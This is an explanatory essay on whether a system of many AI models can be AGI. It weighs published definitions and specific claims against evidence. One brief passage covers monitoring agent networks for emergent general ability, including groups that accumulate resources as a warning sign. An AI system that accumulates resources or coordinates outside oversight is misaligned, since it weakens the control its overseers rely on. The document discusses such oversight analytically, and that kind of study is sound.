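# Can a system composed of many AI models be AGI? How such claims are checked against published definitions

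## What is claimed, and what is needed to check it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that matches a human's breadth and level of ability. Definitions differ beyond that. Most people who write about AGI picture a single model (one trained network). Today they usually mean a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Others think AGI will come, or has already come, as a composed system, meaning two or more separately trained models, or several running copies of one model, that are joined by software and offered or judged as one system.

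Many composed systems consist of agents. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, in which it picks an action such as a web search, receives the result and picks the next action. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general ability may first appear in groups of agents that are not individually general, a possibility they call "patchwork AGI". In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) also expect systems of agents to lead to AGI, but they acknowledge that nobody has a theoretical proof that such systems are better overall than one large model. Both papers make forecasts, while two pieces from February 2026 make claims about systems that already exist.

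### Two claims

In an essay on a personal website, Graeme Lockley argues that people should look for AGI in the whole system, even where no single model in it would qualify. By Lockley's own test, a distributed system is generally intelligent if it keeps long-lived goals without people restating them, reassigns roles as conditions change, finds and adopts tools that nobody built in, diagnoses and corrects its own failures, and solves problems outside its components' training and original design. Lockley thinks existing systems have probably met several of these five criteria, but does not assess them one by one, so a reader cannot tell which were met or by which system. Lockley does not say that distributed AGI certainly exists, only that current ways of thinking would miss it if it did.

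Lockley supports the claim partly with historical examples. The Roman administration, the East India Company and the stock market all did things that no participant could have done alone. Lockley concedes that this comparison is weak because the people in those institutions had general intelligence before anyone coordinated them. The contemporary evidence is mostly OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer, and Moltbook, a social network whose members are such agents. Lockley calls Moltbook "a signpost, not a destination", and reports that agents there gather around shared topics and form lasting relationships, but that their owners' prompts and the platform's limits shape what they do.

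Later measurements weaken even that. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million Moltbook posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. They found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads and that reciprocity between agents was 3.3%, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms. In 92.5% of the communities, every topic appeared in roughly equal proportions, which is hard to reconcile with agents gathering around shared interests, although an earlier study they cite, by Lin and colleagues, did find thematic clusters.

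Their explanation is that every 30 minutes a scheduler in OpenClaw has the agent download a checklist from Moltbook and work through it. When the platform redesigned the checklist at the start of March, daily posting fell by half. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became a step on the checklist. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes another set of instructions, the files in which each owner writes an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. It concludes that Moltbook agents are not fully autonomous, though some owners probably give them much more latitude than others.

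To Lockley's credit, the essay lists in advance what would count against it, including agent communities that never develop the dynamics of human ones. Forty days is too short to show that they never will. But a timer and a checklist are poor evidence that a system keeps goals of its own or reorganises itself.

Nova Spivack, a technology entrepreneur, claims more bluntly in *I Have Built a Working AGI* (2026) that his system, Magenta-1, is AGI. Magenta-1 is a secret research project that combines orchestrated agents, a structured store of knowledge, and people who supervise the work or take part in it. Spivack compares a language model to electricity and says the intelligence lies in the circuit built on top of it.

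Spivack bases the claim on his own observations. He writes that Magenta-1 out-thinks him on subjects in which he is an expert, and that it is self-aware and improves itself much as a highly educated professional analyst would. In the post, he lists no tasks, reports no scores, does not compare Magenta-1 with any other system under stated conditions, and names no outside witness. He says that Magenta-1 currently does only research and analysis, which is a narrow range for a system he calls general. He also reviews and approves any change to Magenta-1's code before the system can adopt it. That is a sensible precaution, but it leaves unclear how much of the improvement comes from the system itself.

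Others claim AGI for single language models. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026), says that current models already qualify, according to Erika Johnson's report for their university. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that OpenAI said in September that AGI may have arrived or be imminent with its new model, Astra.

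### Definition, system, evidence

A claim that a system of many AI models is AGI can be checked only if it comes with a definition of AGI, a particular system, and evidence that the system meets the definition. A claim that lacks one of these may still be true.

Without a definition of AGI, no result can count against the claim. Spivack grants that nobody can give an objective criterion for AGI but still offers a signature of it, a system's capacity to learn from itself, without saying how much of that would be enough. On this problem, Aguilera Briones (2026) writes, "A definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed", in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint that proposes a procedure for judging definitions of AGI.

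Definitions that look complete often omit details needed to test them. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", from the preprint, doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side gets. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly criticizes the popular definition of a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, because it doesn't specify what resources the system may use or how often it may fail. The paper also presents a formal result that a system can satisfy its axioms for general intelligence under one distribution of tasks and stop satisfying them after an arbitrarily small change in that distribution. If that is right, the choice of tasks is part of the definition, so a claimant who leaves it until the day of the test has an incomplete definition.

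Readers can more easily overlook a claim's failure to specify which system it is about. Lockley's essay moves between OpenClaw, Moltbook and research frameworks for teams of agents, and the broadest system it describes is a global mesh of agents that no one controls. Such a mesh has no fixed membership, so nobody could be sure that tests on different days covered the same system. Success in one part of the mesh is also not evidence about another part.

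Where the evidence is missing, the reader has only testimony. Spivack's observations may be accurate, but he built the system and judged its answers himself, on topics he knows. Fluent analysis can impress an expert and still do badly in a blind comparison.

All three parts can be present and the claim still be weak, because the claimant wrote the definition. Aguilera Briones took one strong claim, that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and ran it through five families of definition:

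| What the definition counts | Verdict on the same claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Met |
| Place on a scale of capability levels | Not met |
| Profile of mental abilities | Not met |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not met |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without labour-market evidence |

Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so a second scorer might change some of the verdicts, and the sources are from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are dated. The variation between rows matters more than any single verdict, because the choice of row largely determines the answer. Performance on tasks is the only row scored "met", and it is also the one where a claimant can choose the tasks.

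A definition can be correct even if its author has a stake in the verdict, and the preprint does not claim otherwise. It calls for a record of who wrote the criterion, who gains from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may change the rule later. It also calls for the range of abilities to be fixed before anyone sees how a candidate performs. Such a record would show that Lockley wrote the criteria, chose the evidence and gave the verdict. But the criteria and some conditions for failure are public, so someone else could use them to run a test. For example, a system that needs manual correction more than once per task-hour does not count as autonomous. Spivack's post provides nothing comparable to test with.

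*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), a paper on testing agents made of separate modules, records each claim with its evidence, one of four verdicts and the limits within which the verdict holds. "Supported" and "unsupported" have their usual meanings, except that "unsupported" also covers a test that lacked a condition it needed. "Unresolved" means that an experiment could not distinguish between competing explanations, and "not evaluated" means that nobody ran one. Under this scheme, the claim for Magenta-1 and the claim that existing systems meet Lockley's five criteria are both "not evaluated". Based on the figures from Zerhoudi and colleagues, the narrower claim that Moltbook's agents form lasting relationships is "unsupported", at least for the weeks they observed.

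### Ways of putting models together

The term "composed system" covers arrangements that have little in common. The simplest is a router, which sends each task to one component, so a single model produces each answer. *Building effective agents*, Simon Willison's summary of a guide by the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of sending easy tasks to Haiku, a small model, and harder ones to Sonnet, a larger one.

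In a fixed pipeline, the builder sets the order of steps beforehand, and each step's output becomes the next step's input. For example, one call to a model writes a document and a second call translates it. In a voting system, the calls run in parallel. For example, five copies of a model answer the same arithmetic question, and the software returns the answer that most of them gave.

An orchestrated team has a component, the orchestrator, that splits up the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. Tomašev and colleagues describe a team that writes a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trend, and A turns all of this into a summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. Unlike the pipeline, an orchestrator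 can divide the work differently for each task.

An open network has no central orchestrator and no fixed list of members. Agents belonging to different owners find one another, pass on work and perhaps pay for it. Moltbook is a loose example. Tomašev and colleagues think patchwork AGI could emerge from a network like this, though there might be no clear moment when it does. They would look for a network that routinely solves tasks that no member could solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to pass a threshold for general intelligence, but they do not say where that threshold lies.

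One borderline case is a single model with tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts a model that searches the web, runs code and checks its own work as a single agent, because all of the reasoning happens in one loop. It calls a system multi-agent only when several agents, each backed by a language model, exchange messages or share a memory.

The other is the mixture-of-experts model, which resembles a router with several models behind it. Some layers of such a network contain parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and a small gate sends each fragment of text, often a word or less, to a few of them. But the developer trains the gate and the experts together, as one network, towards one objective. No person assigns the experts their roles, no expert can answer a question by itself, and neighbouring words in a sentence may pass through different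 experts. People therefore usually count the whole as one model. The classification is less clear if a developer trains the experts separately, then fuses them and trains the result further.

### What exactly takes the test

A language model by itself only turns input into output. The harness is the software around it that feeds it input, keeps its notes and memory, and gives it tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. The score can therefore change when the harness changes, even if the model stays the same.

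A result applies to one configuration, meaning an exact version of a system with its components, harness, settings and budget. The number of configurations grows quickly. Kim and colleagues tested 260 by running up to nine models, each alone and in four kinds of team, on six benchmarks.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the rule can matter as much as the tasks. Suppose a system succeeds on 75% of its attempts at some task. Given three tries, it will succeed at least once about 98% of the time and on all three about 42% of the time. A claimant who reports only the first number assumes, without saying so, that one success in three tries is enough. Scoring rules can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that on a test that involved booking a flight, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected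 answer, but the scoring rule counted this as a failure.

### Four views of what AGI requires

People who make or dispute these claims hold, broadly, four views of AGI. The first is that only the behaviour of the whole system counts, whatever is inside it. The second is that AGI must be one unified system applicable to many problems, and that specialised parts joined to pass particular tests do not qualify. The third, which is more demanding, is that a system must have every basic mental ability that people have, without using a strength in one to work around a weakness in another. The fourth is that AGI means learning new skills as efficiently as people do, however many skills the system already has.

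## The view that only the behaviour of the whole system counts

On this view, a composed system is AGI if the whole does what the definition requires, however many models share the work. People already judge one another this way. An employer judges an accountant by the work, not by the structure of the accountant's brain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with human mental abilities. It points out that the brain is also made of parts, and concludes that testers should evaluate an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools. There are practical reasons too, because developers often keep the inner workings secret, the parts may be impossible to separate, and a score for the model alone is a poor guide to the product people use. The paper acknowledges the drawback that the same model then seems more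 intelligent when the software around it improves, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

The wording of published definitions supports this view better than any analogy with brains does. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), another Google DeepMind paper, reviewed nine definitions of AGI or similar concepts and found that most concern what a system can accomplish, not its mechanism. If a definition mentions only results, someone who rejects a candidate because it contains five models has added a condition after seeing the candidate.

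### Legg and Hutter's measure

The most exact version of the view predates language models. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they express this definition as a formula. They count anything that receives information and chooses actions as an agent. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the environment repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent earns a reward of 1 each time it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent would notice after a while and change its guess.

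An agent's score is its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with more weight on the simple ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, written as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, written as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
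- $E$ is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out more than 1 in total. (In the coin game, the rewards would have to be scaled down to fit.)
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
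- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, so missing simple patterns lowers an agent's score the most. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would earn a very high reward at chess but a very low score overall, because it can do nothing else. A crude program that just records which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher overall.

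The formula does not describe how the agent $\pi$ works internally. Legg and Hutter say $\pi$ could even be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. In an orchestrated team of ten models, the software passes each observation to the orchestrator, the models exchange messages, and the team outputs one action. The team counts as one agent with one score because this whole procedure gives a probability for each next action based on the history so far, which is all the framework requires of an agent.

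A combination of models can score higher than any of its members alone. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 4 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/16. Model A earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other, while model B does the reverse. A scores about 0.12 and B about 0.07. With a router that always picks the right model, the pair earns 0.9 in both environments and scores about 0.17. A real router would do somewhat worse, because it would have to infer the environment from its observations and might lose reward in the meantime.

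Legg and Hutter warn that a computer could get a respectable IQ score with a collection of specialised algorithms for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies, yet be almost useless at anything else. Under their formula, such a collection would score badly because it would earn little reward in most environments. Being a collection would not itself lower its score.

Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to two philosophical objections. Ned Block imagined a machine that passes as intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in a giant table. Legg and Hutter answer that if a machine could succeed across a huge range of environments, they would not care whether it used a table. In John Searle's "Chinese room", a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding makes no measurable difference to performance,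 it has no practical importance, and if it does, their measure already reflects it. The same reply answers the objection that no component of a composed system understands the whole task.

The formula is less useful for reaching a verdict, because nobody can compute $K$ exactly and so nobody can compute the score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness worked on turning it into a practical test, which they acknowledge is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the focus on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A simpler problem for claims about AGI is that the scale has no mark for human level. Legg and Hutter do not know where a person would fall on it, and even wonder whether some learning algorithms might compare well with people. Their measure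 therefore allows a composed system as a legitimate candidate for AGI but cannot show that it is AGI.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues do compare systems with people. (Shane Legg is an author of their paper and of the one by Burnell and colleagues, so the agreement among these three works is not independent.) They rate a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do that well. The examples in their grid are from the version of January 2024:

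| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
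| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

The level closest to what many earlier authors meant by AGI is "Competent AGI". To reach it, a system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means that the system is compared with people who have the skill each task requires, so testers would compare its written English with that of literate adults who are fluent in English. "Cognitive" excludes physical tasks, but the tasks must include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help.

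In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues give six principles for defining AGI, the first of which is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". They use it to reject the requirements that AGI think as humans do or be conscious. By the same principle, a system can qualify as AGI even if several models share the work.

The standard is still hard to meet when only the whole system's behaviour counts. A system that routed requests to AlphaFold, Deep Blue and Grammarly would be superhuman at predicting protein shapes, world-class at chess and expert at spelling. It would still be narrow, because it could not do most cognitive tasks or learn new ones. Morris and colleagues say that testers can refute a claim of AGI by finding a few tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot. To support the claim, the system would have to pass a very large share of a benchmark that testers keep extending.

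They did not build that benchmark, and they leave open which tasks belong in it and what share of them a system must pass. In *Scientific American*'s *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Morris described the choice of tasks as still an active area of research. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to having only two columns, "narrow" and "general", and propose five degrees of generality. Finer degrees would help in judging composed systems, because a system that gains abilities one component at a time could stay between "narrow" and "general" for a long time.

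Without agreed tasks, people can place the same systems at different levels. Todd notes in the 2026 post *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 update of the paper put AI at "emerging". In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the consultancy Forrester published a post titled *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

Todd also answers people who say that models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and only lack the right scaffolding (roughly, the harness). Todd doubts the premise, but adds that if nobody has built the scaffolding, AGI does not exist yet. Someone who holds that only the whole system's behaviour counts should agree, because on that view a harness can support a claim of AGI only once it has been built.

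### What "highly autonomous" demands

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, so a system could be Competent AGI even if people used it only as a tool. OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of the definition, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording fits a combination of models as well as a single model. Todd takes the definition to mean that an employer would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. Morris and colleagues consider OpenAI's definition closest to their "Virtuoso" level, though they object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value.

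OpenAI's charter does not specify how autonomous a "highly autonomous" system must be. On the scale used by Morris and colleagues, a level 4 AI leads the work while a person gives guidance and feedback or does some subtasks, and a level 5 AI is fully autonomous. The charter's phrase presumably refers to something near the top of that scale.

OpenAI's requirement that AGI be highly autonomous is harder to check for a composed system than for a single model, because people can do part of the work in more places. Someone may choose the agents, divide up the job, restart a stalled agent, decide between conflicting answers, or judge when the work is finished. The system may be highly autonomous if the orchestrator does all this, but if employees do it, they are a team of people using AI tools. Spivack's Magenta-1 includes people who supervise or take part, so a claim that it meets the requirement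 would need evidence of how well it works without them. A team of agents that writes financial reports unaided has also shown autonomy in only one kind of work, while OpenAI's definition covers most kinds.

A measure based on economic results can also fail to measure ability at all. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, discuss leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. A company could conceivably earn that much from many narrow products without AGI. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a more recent statement of OpenAI's mission, still says that AGI should benefit all of humanity but does not define it.

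### How agents below AGI might reach it together

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues described how patchwork AGI, in which no single agent is general, might, without anyone planning it, meet a definition based only on the whole system's behaviour. The definition they use is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect, because it requires AGI to be able to perform any task that humans can routinely perform, not just most of them.

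Proponents of this view begin by pointing out that AI skills are uneven. A model can solve PhD-level problems and then fail at something easy. A harness designed for a particular field can add to the unevenness by improving an agent's work there and making it worse elsewhere. Agents also have different tools. A network of such agents may therefore have skills that its individual members lack.

Delegation then makes those skills available to the group, because an agent passes each task to whichever agent has the most skill or the right tools. If no agent can do the task alone, several can split it up, restate it or work on it together. The group so gets around the limits of any one member, such as how much text a model can take in at once or what data it was trained on.

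Tomašev and colleagues also give an economic reason to expect such a network. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. That creates demand for many specialised agents, and for routers and orchestrators that can use them well.

For the network to become general, its agents must be able to find one another and communicate, which is why the paper emphasises shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. Deploying agents must also be cheap and easy, or the network will stay sparse. The agents also need some way to coordinate. A better orchestrator could make the network general quite suddenly, or skills could build up slowly. According to the paper, the network might even become general without a central orchestrator, if agents can borrow or buy skills from one another.

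All this is a hypothesis, which the paper does not test experimentally. Its weakest step is the inference that a group that can do many tasks can do any task. Delegation helps when some member has the missing skill, or when the group can divide the task into pieces its members can do. If all the members share a weakness, such as not learning from months of experience, it is unclear how adding more would help. A new way of organising the agents might supply the missing ability, but the paper does not show that it would.

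The paper is also unclear about how much people can participate. It says a group of agents can hire people for narrow specialist tasks or physical work and still be patchwork AGI in a "weaker sense", as long as the agents set the objectives and do the coordinating. It acknowledges that broader participation would make the idea trivial. Yet elsewhere it calls AGI a "state of affairs", an economy of agents in which the main human role is "orchestration and verification". If people do the orchestrating, the agents are not solely responsible for coordination, and the system would also have difficulty meeting OpenAI's requirement of high autonomy.

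To detect a patchwork AGI, the authors propose looking for tasks that no member can solve alone, and tracking both the hardest tasks that the network's best groups can complete and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They would also map which agents interact, to find stable, closely connected groups that could be turning into "intelligence cores". Sudden jumps in a group's problem-solving would be a warning sign, especially if the group was also accumulating resources.

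The mapping methods were originally designed for human social networks and may need extending because agents can be deleted, restarted or copied. Mapping can reveal signs that a network deserves investigation, but someone would still have to test the network as a whole. Testing each agent separately would not be enough because, as *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) explains, the general ability in this scenario belongs to the network of interactions.

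### The tineAI thought experiment

In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the tines are a wolf-like alien species. One tine alone is about as intelligent as a wolf, but four or five form a pack, exchanging thoughts in real time through high-pitched sound. The pack is a single person with human-level intelligence, and a visitor could talk with it as one individual. The tines are confused when humans use the word "person" for a single body.

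"TineAI" is an imagined artificial version of a pack mind, with four easily separated parts. Each part is not very intelligent alone, but together they produce thoughts much like a human's. If a visitor would accept the pack as a person, it seems arbitrary to deny that tineAI is AGI because it has four parts. It would be equally arbitrary to cut the links between the parts before a test and then report that none of them was intelligent. Every AGI that people build may turn out to be made of parts like this.

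The thought experiment is effective against a rule that AGI must be a single model. It does not help show that any actual combination is AGI, because it assumes that the four parts succeed together. It also relies on a very close connection between the parts, since the members of a pack share thoughts as they occur, while the agents in most composed systems send one another messages. Someone who thinks that AGI must be one unified system could therefore accept tineAI and still reject a loosely connected team.

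### Companies, the internet and loose networks

The main objection is that this standard would count too many things as AGI. A large company can write software, fight lawsuits and develop medicines, though none of its employees could do all three. If the behaviour of the whole is enough, perhaps companies and the internet have been AGI for a long time.

A defender can agree that a company is generally capable but deny that it is artificial. Morris and colleagues make a similar distinction when they put Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, in the "General Non-AI" cell of their grid. This answer is sensible, but it requires defenders to look inside the system, at least far enough to see whether people are doing the work.

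A company run entirely by AI would not be excluded on those grounds. Tomašev and colleagues accept the comparison with companies, drawing on work by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that groups can be agents with beliefs and goals different from those of their members. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same idea to fully automated corporations, though their members would already be AGIs. If an automated company did most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult, a consistent defender of this view would have to call it AGI. Critics may find that conclusion odd, but they would still need to show that it is wrong.

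The internet is easier to exclude. Fletcher and Khan point out that Google's search engine has been better than any human at recalling knowledge for at least a decade, yet nobody describes it as AGI. Recall is one task, and most others require a person to search, judge the results and combine them, using the internet as a tool. Legg and Hutter's definition also applies only to systems that take in and produce information to achieve goals, and there is nowhere to submit a task to the internet as a whole and receive its answer.

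A loose network of agents is the hardest case, because it may have no single interface and no common goal. A tester could supply the interface by choosing one agent as the entry point, giving it every task, and counting any agents it recruits as part of the system. The result would apply to the network as reached through that agent during the test. A different agent, with other contacts or less money to spend, might do much worse.

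The lack of a common goal need not prevent a system from being tested as a whole. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the reward comes from the environment, so the tester can set the goal, and the members need not share it. Tomašev and colleagues compare agent networks to financial markets, in which participants pursue their own interests and prices combine their decisions. Paid agents could finish a task that none of them was built to pursue. But they might stop when the money ran out, so a report of the result would have to include the budget.

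These replies work for a network that someone can give a task to. They do not defend a claim about Lockley's global mesh of agents as a whole unless someone first explains what it would mean for the mesh to attempt a task and fail.

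## The view that AGI must be one unified system

On this view, ten narrow programs behind one interface are not AGI, however well they score together. The clearest published version of this rule is in two questions on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Each question needs a definition that someone could check, because forecasters have to know what would settle it.

### The two Metaculus questions

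Two forecasting questions each ask for "a single unified software system" that can do four tasks. A user named Anthony (2020) posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* on 18 January 2020. Barnett (2020) posted a harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, on 23 August. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an early wording of Anthony's task list, and a Manifold question with the same title as Barnett's copies his list for another forecasting site.

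| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test (convince judges in conversation that it is human) of the standard for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust Winograd test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a question set covering many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
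| Problem-solving | Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only its first answer |
| Acting | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware |

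A typical college-educated person could easily do everything on the first list, according to the question. Only some people need to be able to do what is on the second list.

Both questions define "unified" in nearly the same words. The system must be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on a test question, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game or builds the car. According to a note in brackets, this requirement is meant to rule out a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above", as opposed to "a single system applicable to many problems", and is not really a demand for introspection.

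Both questions exclude systems assembled from specialists, and they treat a system's ability to explain its own work as a sign of unity. Forecasters need a sign they can observe because they can rarely look inside a company's system. A credible statement by the developers can be enough to resolve either question, and the question's author and two AI experts can vote on doubtful cases.

Both questions were still open in 2026, when Metaculus listed community estimates of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. An earlier Metaculus list gave 23 June 2028 and February 2033. The general AI question was still open after 10 November 2026, when the estimate was 15 April 2030.

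Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a count by Ethan Mollick, a management professor, in which only the Atari game was outstanding on the easier question in February, so it would be wrong to infer that the clause requiring one unified system is keeping that question open. Mollick did credit three different models, though the question asks for one system: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd test and GPT-4 for the SAT. These are successive OpenAI models, so the newest could probably do what the older ones did, but a forecaster applying the question strictly would want that demonstrated.

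### Ten specialists and a router

The usual argument for such a clause is that anyone who knows a finite list of tests in advance can build one specialist for each test and put a router in front of them. Suppose there are ten tests. Each specialist scores 95% on its own test and 20% on any other, and the router picks the right specialist 90% of the time. The system's score on the list is then

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 87.5\%.$$

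The system scores 20% on an eleventh test, which no specialist was built for. With a perfect router, it would score 95% on the list but still 20% on the new test, because there is no right specialist to choose. The builder could add an eleventh specialist, but the system would then have the same weakness on a twelfth test.

A single model that scores 80% on all eleven tests would score 7.5 points lower than the specialists on the published list, but 60 points higher on the eleventh test. Someone who saw only the list would pick the wrong system. The error grows with the number of tasks that matter. If there were a hundred equally important kinds of task and the builder had covered ten of them, the specialists' average over all hundred would be about 27%.

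The Metaculus questions have four tasks each, and the tasks have been public since 2020. Developers could build a specialist model for each task, so some protection against this is sensible.

Someone who judges only the behaviour of the whole system can accept all of this and ask for more tests instead of a unity requirement. A narrow collection scores low on Legg and Hutter's formula, which has no clause about unity. On this argument, the requirement is a substitute for tests that nobody has run, and enough held-out tasks (ones that neither the system nor its builders have seen) would make it redundant. Anyone defending unity as a requirement in its own right would have to show that a system could pass every behavioural test and still lack intelligence because of how it works inside.

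### Block's machine of stored answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that this is possible. He was criticizing a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without circularity.

Block then describes a machine that meets the definition. A judge exchanges typed sentences with it for an hour. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour of typing, so a very large team of programmers could in principle record every one in which the machine's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out how one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would reply. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The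 judge answers with C. The machine then finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

Block imagines a machine that answers only from stored replies. It would never give a foolish answer, yet he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and stored it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

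One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. He roughly estimates that an hour's test would need about $10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. That seems right as a reply about a definition, but a machine that is only logically possible is a poor guide to what testers will meet in practice.

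Other critics, including Legg and Hutter, reject Block's conclusion itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a journal article replying to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes. If that is correct, Block has not shown that internal processes matter at all.

Even if Block is right about his machine, little of his argument applies to a set of specialists. The part that applies best concerns the router. In one of Block's examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks like a genius, but he is only copying each one's moves against the other, so his play is no evidence of his own intelligence. Likewise, the answers a router passes on are no evidence that the router is intelligent. But the claim at issue is about the router and the specialists together, and the group made up of Jones and the grandmasters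 does include two very good chess players.

The specialist models are unlike the stored conversations in Block's machine. Block says in a footnote that his machine would be just as stupid if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, because its processing is so elementary. A model that solves mathematics problems nobody has written down before does more than retrieve answers. Among specialists, the comparison fits only those that memorised the test answers in training, and it applies equally to a single large model that memorised them. Anthony's limit on SAT exams in the training data addresses memorisation more directly than the unity clause does.

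Block's machine also behaves differently from the ten specialists. It gives a sensible reply to everything, while they fail the eleventh test, so the fault can be found without looking inside them. His argument would be needed only against specialists that never failed, and even then his other remarks give little support to the view that AGI must be one unified system. He imagines Martians who trade with people and write for their journals, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently, and says that refusing to call them intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". In another footnote he allows, without arguing for it, that some systems run by homunculi (small agents inside, each doing a share of the processing) are intelligent. He suggests that this depends on whether the causal relations among their internal states mirror those among ours. By that standard, a mind could be made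 of several models, provided they were connected in the right way.

### What the clause excludes

Forecasters disagree about how hard the "unified system" requirement is to satisfy. In the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet "no" and gave the requirement as one of two reasons. Others consider it easy to satisfy.

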